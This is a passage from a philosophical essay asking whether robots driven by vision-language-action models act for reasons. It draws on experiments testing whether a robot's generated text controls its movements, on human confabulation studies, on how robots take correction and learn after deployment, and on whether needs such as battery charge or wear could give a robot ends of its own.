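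They then trained a planner with a reward for agreement among the scene, its text and its path. On German roads, 61.4% of the new planner's cases were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a planner they had rewarded only for accurate paths. The new planner's paths were about 4% less accurate. In the 66 scenes with added hazards, it responded appropriately and attributed its response to the hazard about five times (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for the best of the other planners.

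Such a reward might make the text control the path, or it might teach the planner to produce text that fits a path it would have chosen anyway. Foutter and colleagues accept that either is possible. Their definition of faithful reasoning requires consistency, but a perfectly consistent text can still be a rationalisation.

### Replacing the stated reason

The better test is to change the text while the scene stays the same. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way, so if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car's path must turn right.

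In an invented example, a robot generates the text "the cup is full, leave it" in 100 trials and leaves the cup in 90 of them. Researchers run another 100 trials with the same coffee and lighting, but replace "full" with "empty" before the network computes the movement. The robot leaves the cup in 88. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two in so few trials, so we have no evidence that the word "full" affects the robot's action.

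The researchers should also empty the cup while leaving the text unchanged. If the robot leaves the empty cup in only 10 of 100 trials while its text still contains "full", the image is controlling the arm. They also need to test a change that ought to make no difference, such as replacing "cup" with "mug", because any unusual text might disrupt the robot. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tests whether software agents' actions change with the information that ought to decide them and stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

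Which words the researchers replace also matters. In "the cup is full, leave it", the first half is a reason and the second half is the plan. If the researchers change "leave it" to "take it" and the robot takes the cup, we learn that the arm follows the plan, but not whether the cup's being full affected what the robot did.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a replacement test in simulation. They tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that generates new text before every ten movements, on ten tasks that share one scene. In some trials they swapped the names of objects in the robot's text, in the instruction, or in both. Each row of the table covers 600 trials.

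| Instruction | Robot's text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | The text it generates from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In one trial, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the altered text named a cream cheese box, and the arm lifted the box. The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because they share the same instruction and starting scenes and differ only in the text. Restoring the correct text improved success on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that it would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but it fell 38 points short. So the text affected this robot's actions, but less than they expected.

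The experiment is limited because the researchers inserted text by a slightly different route from the one the robot's own text takes, and compared the two routes at only one moment. They also counted only success at the original task, so the robot may not have been following the altered text every time it failed. In five trials they examined, the instruction was correct but the text was altered. The robot succeeded in three and went for the wrong object named in the text in the other two.

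The text's influence also varies with the task and the model. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a standard goal already determined more of what the robot should do, swapping the names in the text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues also report an earlier test of another policy, GraspVLA, in which the text described one task and the instruction another. The robot completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

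*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that DeepThinkVLA's movements depended on the object names in its text but not on spatial terms, the order of the steps, or whether the text was coherent. This suggests that the names serve to pick out objects. If "full is the leave cup" would have the same effect as "leave the cup, it is full", the robot isn't using the connection between the reason and the action. DeepThinkVLA's text also mostly states where things are and what to do next, so it contains few reasons that a researcher could replace to test their effect.

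A closer test would use a robot that writes in stages, like Foutter and colleagues' planner, which describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and then names it. Researchers could change "the cup is full" in the robot's text and let it generate the rest. If it then wrote "take it" and took the cup, the change to the stated reason would have altered the decision and, through it, the arm's movement.

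### Why a large effect would not settle it

Suppose that replacing "full" with "empty" in the robot's stated reason had reduced the number of cups it left in place from 90 to 12. The text would clearly affect what the robot did. But if the robot wrote "full" for any cup on a coaster, it still would not be leaving cups because they were full. Researchers would therefore also have to move the coasters and see what the robot writes.

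The robot might also treat its text as an order. Jia gave language models a decisive piece of information that belonged to a different event, and GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. Such effects show that a model acts on the text it receives, which is different from acting on a fact that it takes the text to state. Jia does not claim that they reveal how a model works inside.

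A very large effect in the replacement test would be a bad sign in one respect. The cup is full and the camera shows it, so a robot that always acted on the altered sentence would pick up the cup and spill the coffee. A waiter who had the thought "it's empty" while looking at a full cup would look again. If the robot responded to whether its reason was true, we would expect the coffee in view to limit the effect of a false sentence.

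A small effect also doesn't prove that the stated reason is false. The waiter says "it was full" after he has left the cup, so his sentence cannot have caused him to leave it. It can still be true, and it can express his reason if the same grasp of the situation led him both to leave the cup and to give that answer. A robot's text might similarly be a by-product of the process that turned the arm. The 88 trials are evidence against the idea that the robot decided by writing the sentence, but they don't show that the coffee was irrelevant. The trials with an empty cup suggest that it mattered.

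### People get their reasons wrong too

It would be unfair to hold robots to a standard that people don't meet. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour, because they can't identify the actual causes by introspection.

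In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly handed over the other photograph and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some defended a choice they had not made by citing a feature that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

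The closest human parallel to a layered robot comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the half that controlled one such patient's speech and a snow scene to the other half. His left hand, controlled by the half that had seen the snow, picked a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation was fluent and sensible, but it had nothing to do with why his hand had picked the shovel.

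The cricket batsmen who believe they watch the ball all the way make a different kind of mistake. In 2000, Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded the eye movements of three batsmen and found that they watched the ball leave the bowling machine, then looked ahead to where it would bounce before it got there. A batsman who says he watched the ball throughout is wrong about where he looked, but he is right that he was trying to hit the ball, and he may well be right that he played a defensive stroke because it was heading for the stumps.

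These experiments do not show that people are generally wrong about why they act. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair. They were wrong about a hidden influence on their choice, but they still knew they were choosing stockings. Choice blindness is harder to dismiss because people gave reasons for a choice they had not made, though the experimenters had deceived them about what they had chosen. In ordinary cases, such as leaving a full cup, people's answers fit well with what they do before and after. A few false explanations shouldn't disqualify a robot either, but its answers would need to fit its behaviour about as consistently as people's do.

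Nisbett and Wilson's work also suggests a way to apply Anscombe's condition to robots. They found that people's explanations often matched the guesses of others who had only heard about the situation, which suggested that the people had no special access to the causes. Researchers could ask a robot why it left a cup, and ask the same question of a second copy of its language model that had only seen the video. They could then ask both to predict what the robot would do if the cup had a lid, or if there were a bowl of soup instead. If the copy predicted just as well, an observer could have supplied everything in the robot's answer. If the robot did consistently better, its answer would draw on something that also guides its actions. The test would not show whether the robot could be responsible for that answer.

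### How Dreyfus and McDowell would read the results

Dreyfus could welcome much of this evidence. His driver starts with rules and ends up responding directly to the road. Similarly, the simulated robots that Chen and colleagues trained benefited from learning to write reasoning, which they later no longer needed. He would expect written reasoning to matter more with unfamiliar objects, where a person would also stop and think. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that when two general-purpose models reasoned before choosing each action, they did better at perception and planning but worse at tasks that needed precise action, such as alignment. This is close to Dreyfus's view of Chuck Knoblauch, but the resemblance may be superficial because these models had no practised bodily skill for thought to disrupt.

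Hubert Dreyfus thought that an expert who explains a stroke by citing an old rule is making up a reason afterwards. He would be especially pleased with how Zawalski and colleagues produced their training data, because Gemini made up reasons for the operators' movements in much the same way. The explanations in the data were therefore reconstructions, but the operators may still have had reasons of their own, since nobody asked them.

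McDowell would probably deny that a reason must appear as a sentence before the movement. His walker at the signpost turns right without saying anything to herself, so a robot that works equally well without text could still meet his condition. He would care more about whether the robot could give its reason when asked, and whether its action had drawn on the same capacity it used to answer. DeepThinkVLA's insensitivity to whether its text is coherent should therefore trouble him more than a lack of text would, because someone who grasps "it is full" as a reason to leave the cup can tell that "it is empty" does not support the same conclusion.

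The ablations and replacement tests do not measure what McDowell asks for, because they concern text that the robot produces before it moves. Comparing the robot with a copy that only watched would come closer to measuring it. Even if the robot did better than the copy, McDowell could still ask whether it would give up "it was full" as a reason once somebody pointed out that the cup had a lid.

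## Can the robot revise its conduct and its standards?

People manage three kinds of revision every day. A waiter who feels his tray tip levels it, adjusting a movement in progress. If he has left a full cup behind because it might spill, and somebody points out that it has a lid, he gives up that reason and changes his plan by going back for the cup. He can also change the standard by which he judges success. He may have thought that a table was well cleared when it was bare, and come to think that it is well cleared only if no guest felt hurried.

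Dreyfus requires only that a person adjust her movements in skilled coping. He thinks people change their plans in a different frame of mind. In his reply to McDowell, he lists learning, problem solving and responding to coaching as activities in which a person does experience herself as a subject monitoring what she does. McDowell requires more, because someone who acts on a reason as such must be able to drop it when it turns out to be a bad one. He holds that she also has a standing obligation to reflect on her standards, though she may examine and keep them.

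For those who think responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, each kind of revision makes a robot more responsive, but a robot can respond to reasons without having all three. On the social view, changing a plan when challenged is a large part of being answerable, and a full participant can also dispute the standard others apply to her.

### Recovering from a shove

When someone shoves a walking robot from the right, its body tilts left. Its sensors detect the tilt, and the policy then outputs joint targets that put the left foot further out. Engineers prepare a policy for this by shoving the simulated robot at random moments during training, varying how slippery the ground is, and rewarding movements that keep it upright. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues also used simulation to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to get up after a fall, and the policy worked on the real robot.

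Vision-language-action models are often slower to adjust because they output movements in chunks. If somebody nudges a cup while a robot is reaching for it, and the robot finishes the whole chunk before using another image, it will reach for where the cup was. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) describes a remedy for models that produce movements by removing noise in several steps. The robot waits until just before each movement to compute the last step, using the latest image. On real robots, this raised the average success rate from 51% to 73%.

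Dreyfus says that an absorbed person needs only the ability to start monitoring herself if her brain, which compares her current performance with how things went before, sends an "alarm signal". Her attention then returns to what she is doing, and the situation draws the right adjustments out of her. Small departures don't set off the alarm, so the robot's practised recovery from a shove is closer to absorbed coping than to the return of attention.

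The alarm matters when the usual adjustments fail. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm controlled by π0.5 tries to put a bowl into a top drawer. The arm gets stuck at the drawer and stays there until the 13.3-second time limit. A person would have noticed long before then that this wasn't working. The policy keeps receiving new images, but nothing in it ends the attempt.

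### "That's not trash"

A person can get a robot out of such a situation by telling it what is wrong. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) presents a layered system that responds to speech in the middle of a task. The upper model turns the camera images and the person's words into a short command, and π0 carries it out. The upper model computes a new command every second, and immediately when somebody speaks. When a robot clearing a table picked up a bowl and a person said "that's not trash", it put the bowl back down. The upper model could work out what "that" meant because it had the images as well as the words.

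Few recordings of robots contain such remarks, so Shi and colleagues had another model invent them. They cut the operators' demonstrations into short skills, such as picking up a piece of lettuce, and asked the model what a person might have said just before each one. When trained without this dialogue, the robot ignored objections like the one about the bowl. π0 on its own did not react to remarks made during the task. *WCM* (2026) describes this as the usual situation, in which words help a policy predict its next movement but rarely give a person a lasting way to revise the goal while the robot is working.

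"That's not trash" gives the robot a reason, whereas "leave it alone" is an order. Either remark can make the robot put the bowl down, so that response doesn't show that it can tell a reason from an order. The training also paired each recorded movement with invented remarks that could have led to it, so it favoured going along with whatever the person said. Researchers could test this by saying "that's not trash" about a crumpled napkin, since a waiter told the same thing would look again and probably disagree.

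Later systems also change course when someone speaks to them. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), a robot picked up one tool, then put it down after a correction and went back to choose another. Corrections like this one, which change what the robot does, have worked much better than corrections to how it does it.

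Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected 390 failed runs by three general-purpose policies in simulation. For each failure, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction of a sentence or two. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting point. The robots succeeded 28.2% of the time without advice, 12.8% with the correction added to the instruction, and 11.8% with a reversed correction that gave the opposite advice.

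The last figure, which makes advice look harmful, comes from a comparison that isn't quite fair. The plain retry used a new random seed, the number that fixes the chance variation in a policy's movements, while the corrected attempts kept the seed with which the robot had failed. Comparing good advice with reversed advice is a better test, and that difference was too small to be statistically clear for any of the policies. This suggests that the robots were hardly using the content of the advice, whatever other effect it had.

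Park and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole demonstration. They retrained policies on the same movements, but with descriptions of the separate parts. The arm then moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, compared with about 53% before and 50% expected by chance. So this kind of network can learn to follow such corrections. But success at the tasks did not consistently improve, and none of the policies reliably followed instructions they needed, such as which way to go around a transparent barrier.

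Kwon and colleagues got much better results by applying the correction to the policy's output, so that the policy didn't have to interpret it. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds the resulting push to the policy's movement. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, the arm picked up and placed a familiar object in only 10 of 30 attempts. With one corrective sentence for each run of trials that had been failing, it succeeded in all 30.

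This is more like physically steering the robot than telling it something. The sentence helped only when the robot had the right object and the right plan but moved too far or not far enough, and over 70% of the failing instructions in simulation involved some other kind of error. The system also repeats the correction whether or not the robot needs it, and Kwon and colleagues say that the correction is "replayed, never learned". On one simulated task, it would have rescued 5 of 9 failed runs and spoiled 8 of 41 successful ones.

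### Detecting failure from inside

A robot could also change its plan without anyone telling it to, if it could detect that the plan was failing. *SAFE* (2025) reports that the information needed to detect failure is often available inside the policy. The study recorded the internal values of several vision-language-action models as robots worked, labelled each complete run as a success or a failure, and trained a small separate network to turn those values into a failure score. On simulated tasks that were new to this detector, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

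In some of the failures, the gripper missed the object and the arm still went on to the placing movement, even though the detector could recognise the failure from changes in the policy's internal values. The detector may have learned to recognise the unusual images and positions that missed grasps and dropped pots produce, so its success doesn't prove that the policy represents failure as failure.

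The detector is nevertheless fairly close to Dreyfus's alarm signal, since it evaluates the current run by how earlier runs went. But Dreyfus's expert then becomes attentive and deals with the problem herself, whereas in this design the robot stops or a person takes over. A layered system could send the alarm to its upper model, which could look for another way to do the task. The robot could then change its plan because the plan was failing, though people would still have supplied the examples of failure.

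### Knowing when to ask

A robot can avoid some mistakes by asking before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when a robot should ask. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a score between 0 and 1. These scores can be badly overconfident, so KnowNo does not use them unadjusted.

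It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases. Ren and colleagues collected 400 situations and had people mark the correct step in each. Suppose they want the correct step to survive the threshold in at least 85% of new situations. They arrange the 400 cases by the score that the model gave to the correct step, from highest to lowest, and count down to case number

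(400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

The correct step's score in that case becomes the threshold. If the model often gives correct steps low scores, the threshold will be low, more options will pass it, and the robot will ask more often. In practice, Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower to reduce the risk of excluding the correct step, in case the 400 cases happen to be unrepresentative.

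Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the robot has three options. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.55, putting the metal bowl in scores 0.35, and moving both bowls aside scores 0.10. The first two exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. A robot that always took the highest-scoring option would have put the plastic bowl in without asking. If the scores were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first option would exceed the threshold, and the robot would act without asking.

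On a real robot in an office kitchen, the system chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and completed the task 76% of the time. Without help, it completed the task 51% of the time. But when it could ask for help, it did so in 67% of trials. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it holds only if new situations resemble the 400 earlier ones, the description of the scene is accurate, and the person answers correctly.

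Later work tries to have the robot ask fewer questions and to cover its movements as well. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that poor scores leave many options in play, so the robot asks too often. In its method, a model predicts the result of each candidate movement before the robot decides whether it needs help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by whether complete runs succeed, because a slightly doubtful movement early on can affect everything that follows.

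Asking for help could count as a move in Brandom's game, since the robot leaves a question to somebody else and acts on the answer. But the robot's doubt in KnowNo is limited. It asks because too many options remain, and it would not ask if the model gave 0.95 to the metal bowl. People also choose how often the robot may fail, and the method assumes that they answer the robot's questions correctly. The robot can therefore discover that it does not know which bowl to use, but it cannot discover that the person has chosen the wrong one.

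### Learning after deployment

The robot's weights do not change in any of these experiments, so a mistake that someone corrects may return later. Some engineers therefore save the corrections. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes systems in which spoken corrections steer the robot during a task and also become data for updating its policy.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model on its own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these records to estimate the value V of a situation, which is roughly the negative of the number of steps left until success. Situations that lead to failure get a much lower value.

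The value estimate lets the engineers judge a movement in the middle of an attempt, long before anyone knows how the attempt will end. Each step costs 1, so the advantage of the movements over the next ten steps is

A = −10 + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the network estimates that it has 100 steps to go, so V is −100. If the estimate is 80 ten steps later, then A = −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, and the robot is ten steps ahead of expectation. If the robot instead crumples a sleeve during those ten steps and the estimate rises to 105, then A = −10 − 105 + 100 = −15, and it is fifteen steps behind. The actual system rescales V to lie between −1 and 0. This is the same comparison as δ in the actor-critic method that attracted Dreyfus, but it covers several steps and does not discount later ones.

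Amin and colleagues set a threshold for each task and mark movements above it "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". The policy then learns to imitate all the movements, with the mark as part of its input. When the robot is running, the engineers can supply the positive mark to get the better movements. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

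One of their experiments comes close to a change of standard. In an ordinary laundry test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts and stack it within 200 seconds. A stricter test also required the shirt's collar to be centred and facing up, and the researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the existing policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human takeovers, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

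The robot changed how it folded shirts after the researchers changed what counted as a good fold. The value network learned which positions of the cloth tend to lead to a collar that faces up, which is knowledge about how to meet the researchers' standard. If people had labelled collar-down folds as successes, the same procedure would have favoured those instead.

People also ran the retraining. They labelled the outcomes, put the shirts back and decided when to start another round. Each round started from the original pretrained model rather than the latest policy, to keep the policy from drifting. So no single policy went through the whole process of failing, being corrected and improving. Only the growing dataset and the people in charge of it carried the results of one round into the next. When operators took over the controls, the system labelled all their movements as positive, on the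 assumption that experts correct well, so it could not learn from its records that a correction had been a mistake.

More recent projects spread this learning over many machines. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a shared policy from the experience of a fleet of working robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots improve a shared policy while they are in use, without further expert demonstrations. One robot can thus improve because of another's mistakes. Such a fleet still needs something to determine which results are better.

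*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that comes closer to revising the standard itself. The robot's reward function depends on a list of task features. When a person objects in ordinary language, a language model can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific, or remove an irrelevant one. If a robot had learned to leave cups on coasters, a person might tell it that the coffee matters and the coaster doesn't. The system could then remove the coaster from the list and add how full the cup is, and the robot would plan its movements accordingly.

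The correction in this case changes what the robot aims at through the meaning of the person's words. But the method is meant to align the robot's features with what the person wants, and it gives the robot no grounds for keeping a feature that the person wrongly rejects. Even if a robot had such grounds, the standard it applied might not be its own.

### Is an error signal enough?

Many philosophers would deny that any of these robots recognises a mistake. Someone who recognises a mistake understands that her action fell short of some standard, and changes what she does because of that. An error signal can bring about the same change in something that understands no standard. When a piano tuner hears that a string is flat and tightens it, the piano then sounds right, but only the tuner recognised that the note was wrong. Similarly, labels and gradients can change a policy until it folds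 collars upwards, and only the people who labelled the old folds need to know what was wrong with them.

This argument shows that correction by an error signal isn't sufficient for recognising a mistake, but not that the two are incompatible. Neuroscientists have found cells in monkeys' brains whose activity resembles δ, rising when a reward is better than expected and falling when it is worse. Human brains probably learn partly in this way, and nobody concludes that people never recognise their mistakes. So it would be unfair to conclude that a robot can't recognise its mistakes merely because an error signal shaped it.

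Defenders of robots can also reply that human practice begins with correction by others. A small child who calls a cow a dog hears "no, cow" long before she can say what makes the word correct. In 1969, Wilfrid Sellars described how such correction could lead to genuine rule-following. The adults know how the child ought to speak, and they train her until she does. At first she only conforms to their rules, but later she learns to apply them herself and can train others. If the adults' standards can become hers, we can't rule out a robot as a rational agent just because people supplied its standards and ran its training.

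The reply is persuasive about where an ability can come from, but it doesn't show that any current robot has got beyond the early stage. The child eventually corrects herself when nobody is watching, corrects other people, and sometimes refuses a correction because it is wrong. Robots have made some progress with the first of these, though often with a separate detector and a person ready to take over. The other two would require a robot to treat a correction as possibly mistaken. π∗0.6 learns from its operators' corrections as if they were always right. One might begin to teach a child this way, but a child who never got further would not understand why her teachers' corrections were corrections.

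## Are the reasons the robot's own?

Suppose a robot passes every test described so far. It leaves full cups alone because they are full, the features that guide its arm also guide its answers, and it refuses a correction that is wrong. Someone may object that a spill is bad for the diner and for the company that sold the robot, but makes no difference to the robot. On this view, the robot only serves other people's reasons, as a lock serves a householder's reasons for keeping burglars out.

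As an argument, the objection runs:

1. An agent acts for a reason only if something counts for the agent itself.
2. For present robots, a reward function or a set of demonstrations defines success, and people supply both.
3. If people supply an agent's standard of success, nothing counts for the agent itself.
4. Therefore, present robots do not act for reasons.

The claim about present robots is well supported. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses is its own. A network trained on labelled examples fails both tests, because it cannot tell whether an output was right until somebody supplies the answer. A controller that keeps an arm on a set path can at least measure how far the arm has strayed, and reinforcement learning also takes account of later consequences. But engineers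 chose the path and wrote the reward. Some researchers reward a robot for getting better at predicting its surroundings, which makes it explore without telling it what to find, but they still decided that better prediction was worth rewarding.

### Needs, wear and a flat battery

Rafiee and Sutton draw on enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that treats perceiving and thinking as activities of a body in its surroundings. An organism must maintain itself or die, so things can go well or badly for it regardless of what anyone else wants. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium even though nobody decided it should be. This standard is easier for a machine to meet than Dreyfus's, which required a body and needs like ours, because any needs would do.

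In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to turn the idea into something engineers could build. They count an agent as embodied to the extent that the world can change its sensors, its policy or its actuators, the parts that move it. A typical simulated robot is only slightly embodied, because events in the simulation change its policy during training but can't blur its vision or weaken its legs. An illness, by contrast, can change how an animal sees, moves and decides. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that such changes make it more likely to enter a terminal state, in which nothing it does makes any difference.

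Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a vulnerable agent to protect its options. They measure these by empowerment, roughly how much its actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has one certain result, empowerment is

log₂ N

where N is the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time. A robot that can bring about eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a jammed shoulder leaves it only two, it has 1 bit. With a flat battery, it stays where it is whatever its policy computes, so it has log₂ 1 = 0.

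A robot that looks after its battery and joints therefore makes a good test case. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes robots whose reward depends on their internal state, so that they favour actions that keep them running. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each table it clears. It also earns a point for each percentage point its charge rises towards a set point, and loses a point for each percentage point its charge falls further below it. If the charge is 30% and the set point is 80%, recharging to 80% earns 50 points. Clearing a table uses 5 percentage points of charge and so earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot goes to its charger. If the engineers lower the set point to 20%, recharging earns nothing and clearing the table earns the full 10, so the robot carries on working.

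The robot is now managing its battery, but the same calculation would work with any other number. If engineers connected the robot to a dial on the wall instead, it would keep the dial above 80 in the same way. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy has variables named hunger, thirst and curiosity. It babbles to express whichever is most urgent, and a person learns by trial and error whether to offer a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. Reachy doesn't need cookies to operate, so its hunger is more like the dial than the battery. Whether a variable represents a need depends on what happens to the robot when the variable leaves its target range, and the reward function doesn't determine that.

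Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, deny that a battery is enough either: "Your phone does not 'care' if you fail to charge its battery." Engineers can program the phone to emit increasingly urgent reminders, but if it dies, its owner can plug it in tomorrow and it will work as before. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that rescue by someone else doesn't matter, since they define terminal states from the agent's own standpoint and a dead phone can't plug itself in. They seem right that an agent can have something to lose even if someone else can rescue it, as a swimmer whose heart stops does even if a lifeguard restarts it. But we already believed that the swimmer had something to lose, and whether the phone does is the point in dispute.

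Wear is a better case than battery charge, because a worn knee is still worn the next day. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which motors lose strength and sensors lose precision as damage builds up. A humanoid trained this way might learn to take shorter steps to reduce wear on its knee. Yet a technician can replace the knee, and if the robot is destroyed in a fall, its policy still runs on other robots. When 96 robots share a policy, it is unclear whose survival the shorter steps protect.

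Beaulieu and Kriegman want a machine to continually help form and repair its own body, including its senses. They admire an experiment from the late 1950s in which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy only where the output showed some response to sound. The circuits became sensitive to vibration, though nobody had designed a sensor for it. A robot with a battery gauge, by contrast, has only the senses its makers gave it. But this standard seems too strict for acting for reasons, since human adults act for reasons without growing new sense organs, even though their bodies did grow the ones they have.

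Beaulieu and Kriegman's essay also contains a good argument against basing reasons on vulnerability alone. Whirlpools and soufflés fall apart, and nobody thinks this gives them a point of view. They say the risk of destruction means something only if there are reasons for which one acts to prevent it. If so, fragility can't be the whole source of an agent's reasons, because the agent must already value something before its fragility matters to it.

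### From the battery to the diner

Even a robot with a real stake in its battery would not yet have the waiter's reason for leaving the cup. Spilled coffee might get into the robot's wrist and ruin a motor, which would give it a reason of its own to leave the cup, but the waiter's reason concerns the diner.

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that care for others can grow out of self-maintenance. If a waiter recharges the robot and repairs its gripper, a robot that looks far enough ahead will do better if he stays well. It might even come to model him as an extension of itself, because he is reliable and their futures are connected. This plausibly explains why the robot would look after the waiter, but it is a much less plausible explanation of why it would look after a diner who will never see it again.

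They also expect a vulnerable agent to be wary of anything it cannot undo. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, but smashing the jar or spilling coffee is not. A robot with this caution might well leave the cup, but it would be just as reluctant to crack an egg unless it could also tell which irreversible changes are bad.

The experiments they cite do not close the gap. In one simulation, two agents each had to keep their internal variables within bounds to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the partner's deviation from its set points counted towards the drive they were trying to reduce, so the design already included concern for the partner. In another, an agent that sought the greatest possible variety of actions and states gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move about. It did so once its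 representation included the pet's states, which meant that the pet's movements added to the variety. This agent had no explicit goal of helping, so the experiment is better evidence for their view. But the agent valued variety, and the pet's movements can add variety even when they put the pet in danger.

### Ends that came from someone else

A child's standards can become her own even though adults supplied them. The same seems true of ends, including those evolution gave us, such as eating sweet food and avoiding heights. The waiter may avoid scalding guests only because somebody taught him to, but we don't conclude that the reason is really his teacher's. So the objection's third step is false as a general rule.

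A company built the robot to serve its customers, whereas evolution had no purpose for the waiter. A defender of the objection might appeal to this difference, but parents sometimes raise a daughter to take over the family restaurant, and she may come to want it to do well for its own sake. The end is hers partly because she can notice when it conflicts with other things she wants, defend it to a friend who thinks she is wasting her life, or give it up. Fischer and Ravizza's condition that an agent must own the mechanism behind her actions also concerns what she does with her starting point. Present robots can do little of this, so the obstacle to their owning their ends is their limited abilities, not the fact that people set their goals.

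"Counts for the agent" is also ambiguous. If it means that the agent must stand to gain or lose, acting for a reason does not require it. A waiter on his last shift can move a cup away from a stranger's child even though nothing will happen to him if he doesn't. If it means only that the consideration must bear on some end the agent has, the requirement is reasonable, but that end could be that nobody gets hurt. Semler suggests that an agent without feelings might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying the selfish ones. Even Beaulieu and Kriegman, who think resistance to dissolution is essential, allow in a note that an agent might be preserving an identity or a commitment instead of its body.

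This leaves the question of whether the robot has any ends or only moves as if it did. On some common theories, having an end takes little. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, a robot that keeps coffee off the floor by many different means may want the coffee not to spill.

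Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a further condition to exclude marionettes. However lifelike a marionette is, an explanation of each of its movements has to include the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. A remote-controlled robot is a marionette in this sense, but a robot running a trained policy isn't, because the people who recorded the demonstrations were thinking about other cups, and nobody may have thought about the cup the robot is now handling. The condition is therefore a sensible way to separate a robot's ends from its operator's. It doesn't show that every robot without an operator has ends, and in their view a self-driving car is a much weaker candidate than a system that plans in words.

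### Derived meaning

Another version of the objection is that the features in the robot's network may be about the coffee only because people use or interpret them that way, as with a map of a city. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, raises this objection to transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many robot policies.

Keshet says that a thermometer has derived intentionality. If it shows 22 °C when the room is at 18 °C, it is malfunctioning, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has intrinsic intentionality, because the thought means something to her and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does, which in turn requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard actions as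 one's own. Because he thinks transformers have neither, he concludes that they are not responsible for anything.

The title refers to how these models produce output. They compute a probability for each possible next word and then usually pick one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet is right that this randomness is not choice, but it isn't evidence against choice either. Engineers can remove it by always taking the most probable output, and it would be odd if a robot's being an agent depended on that setting.

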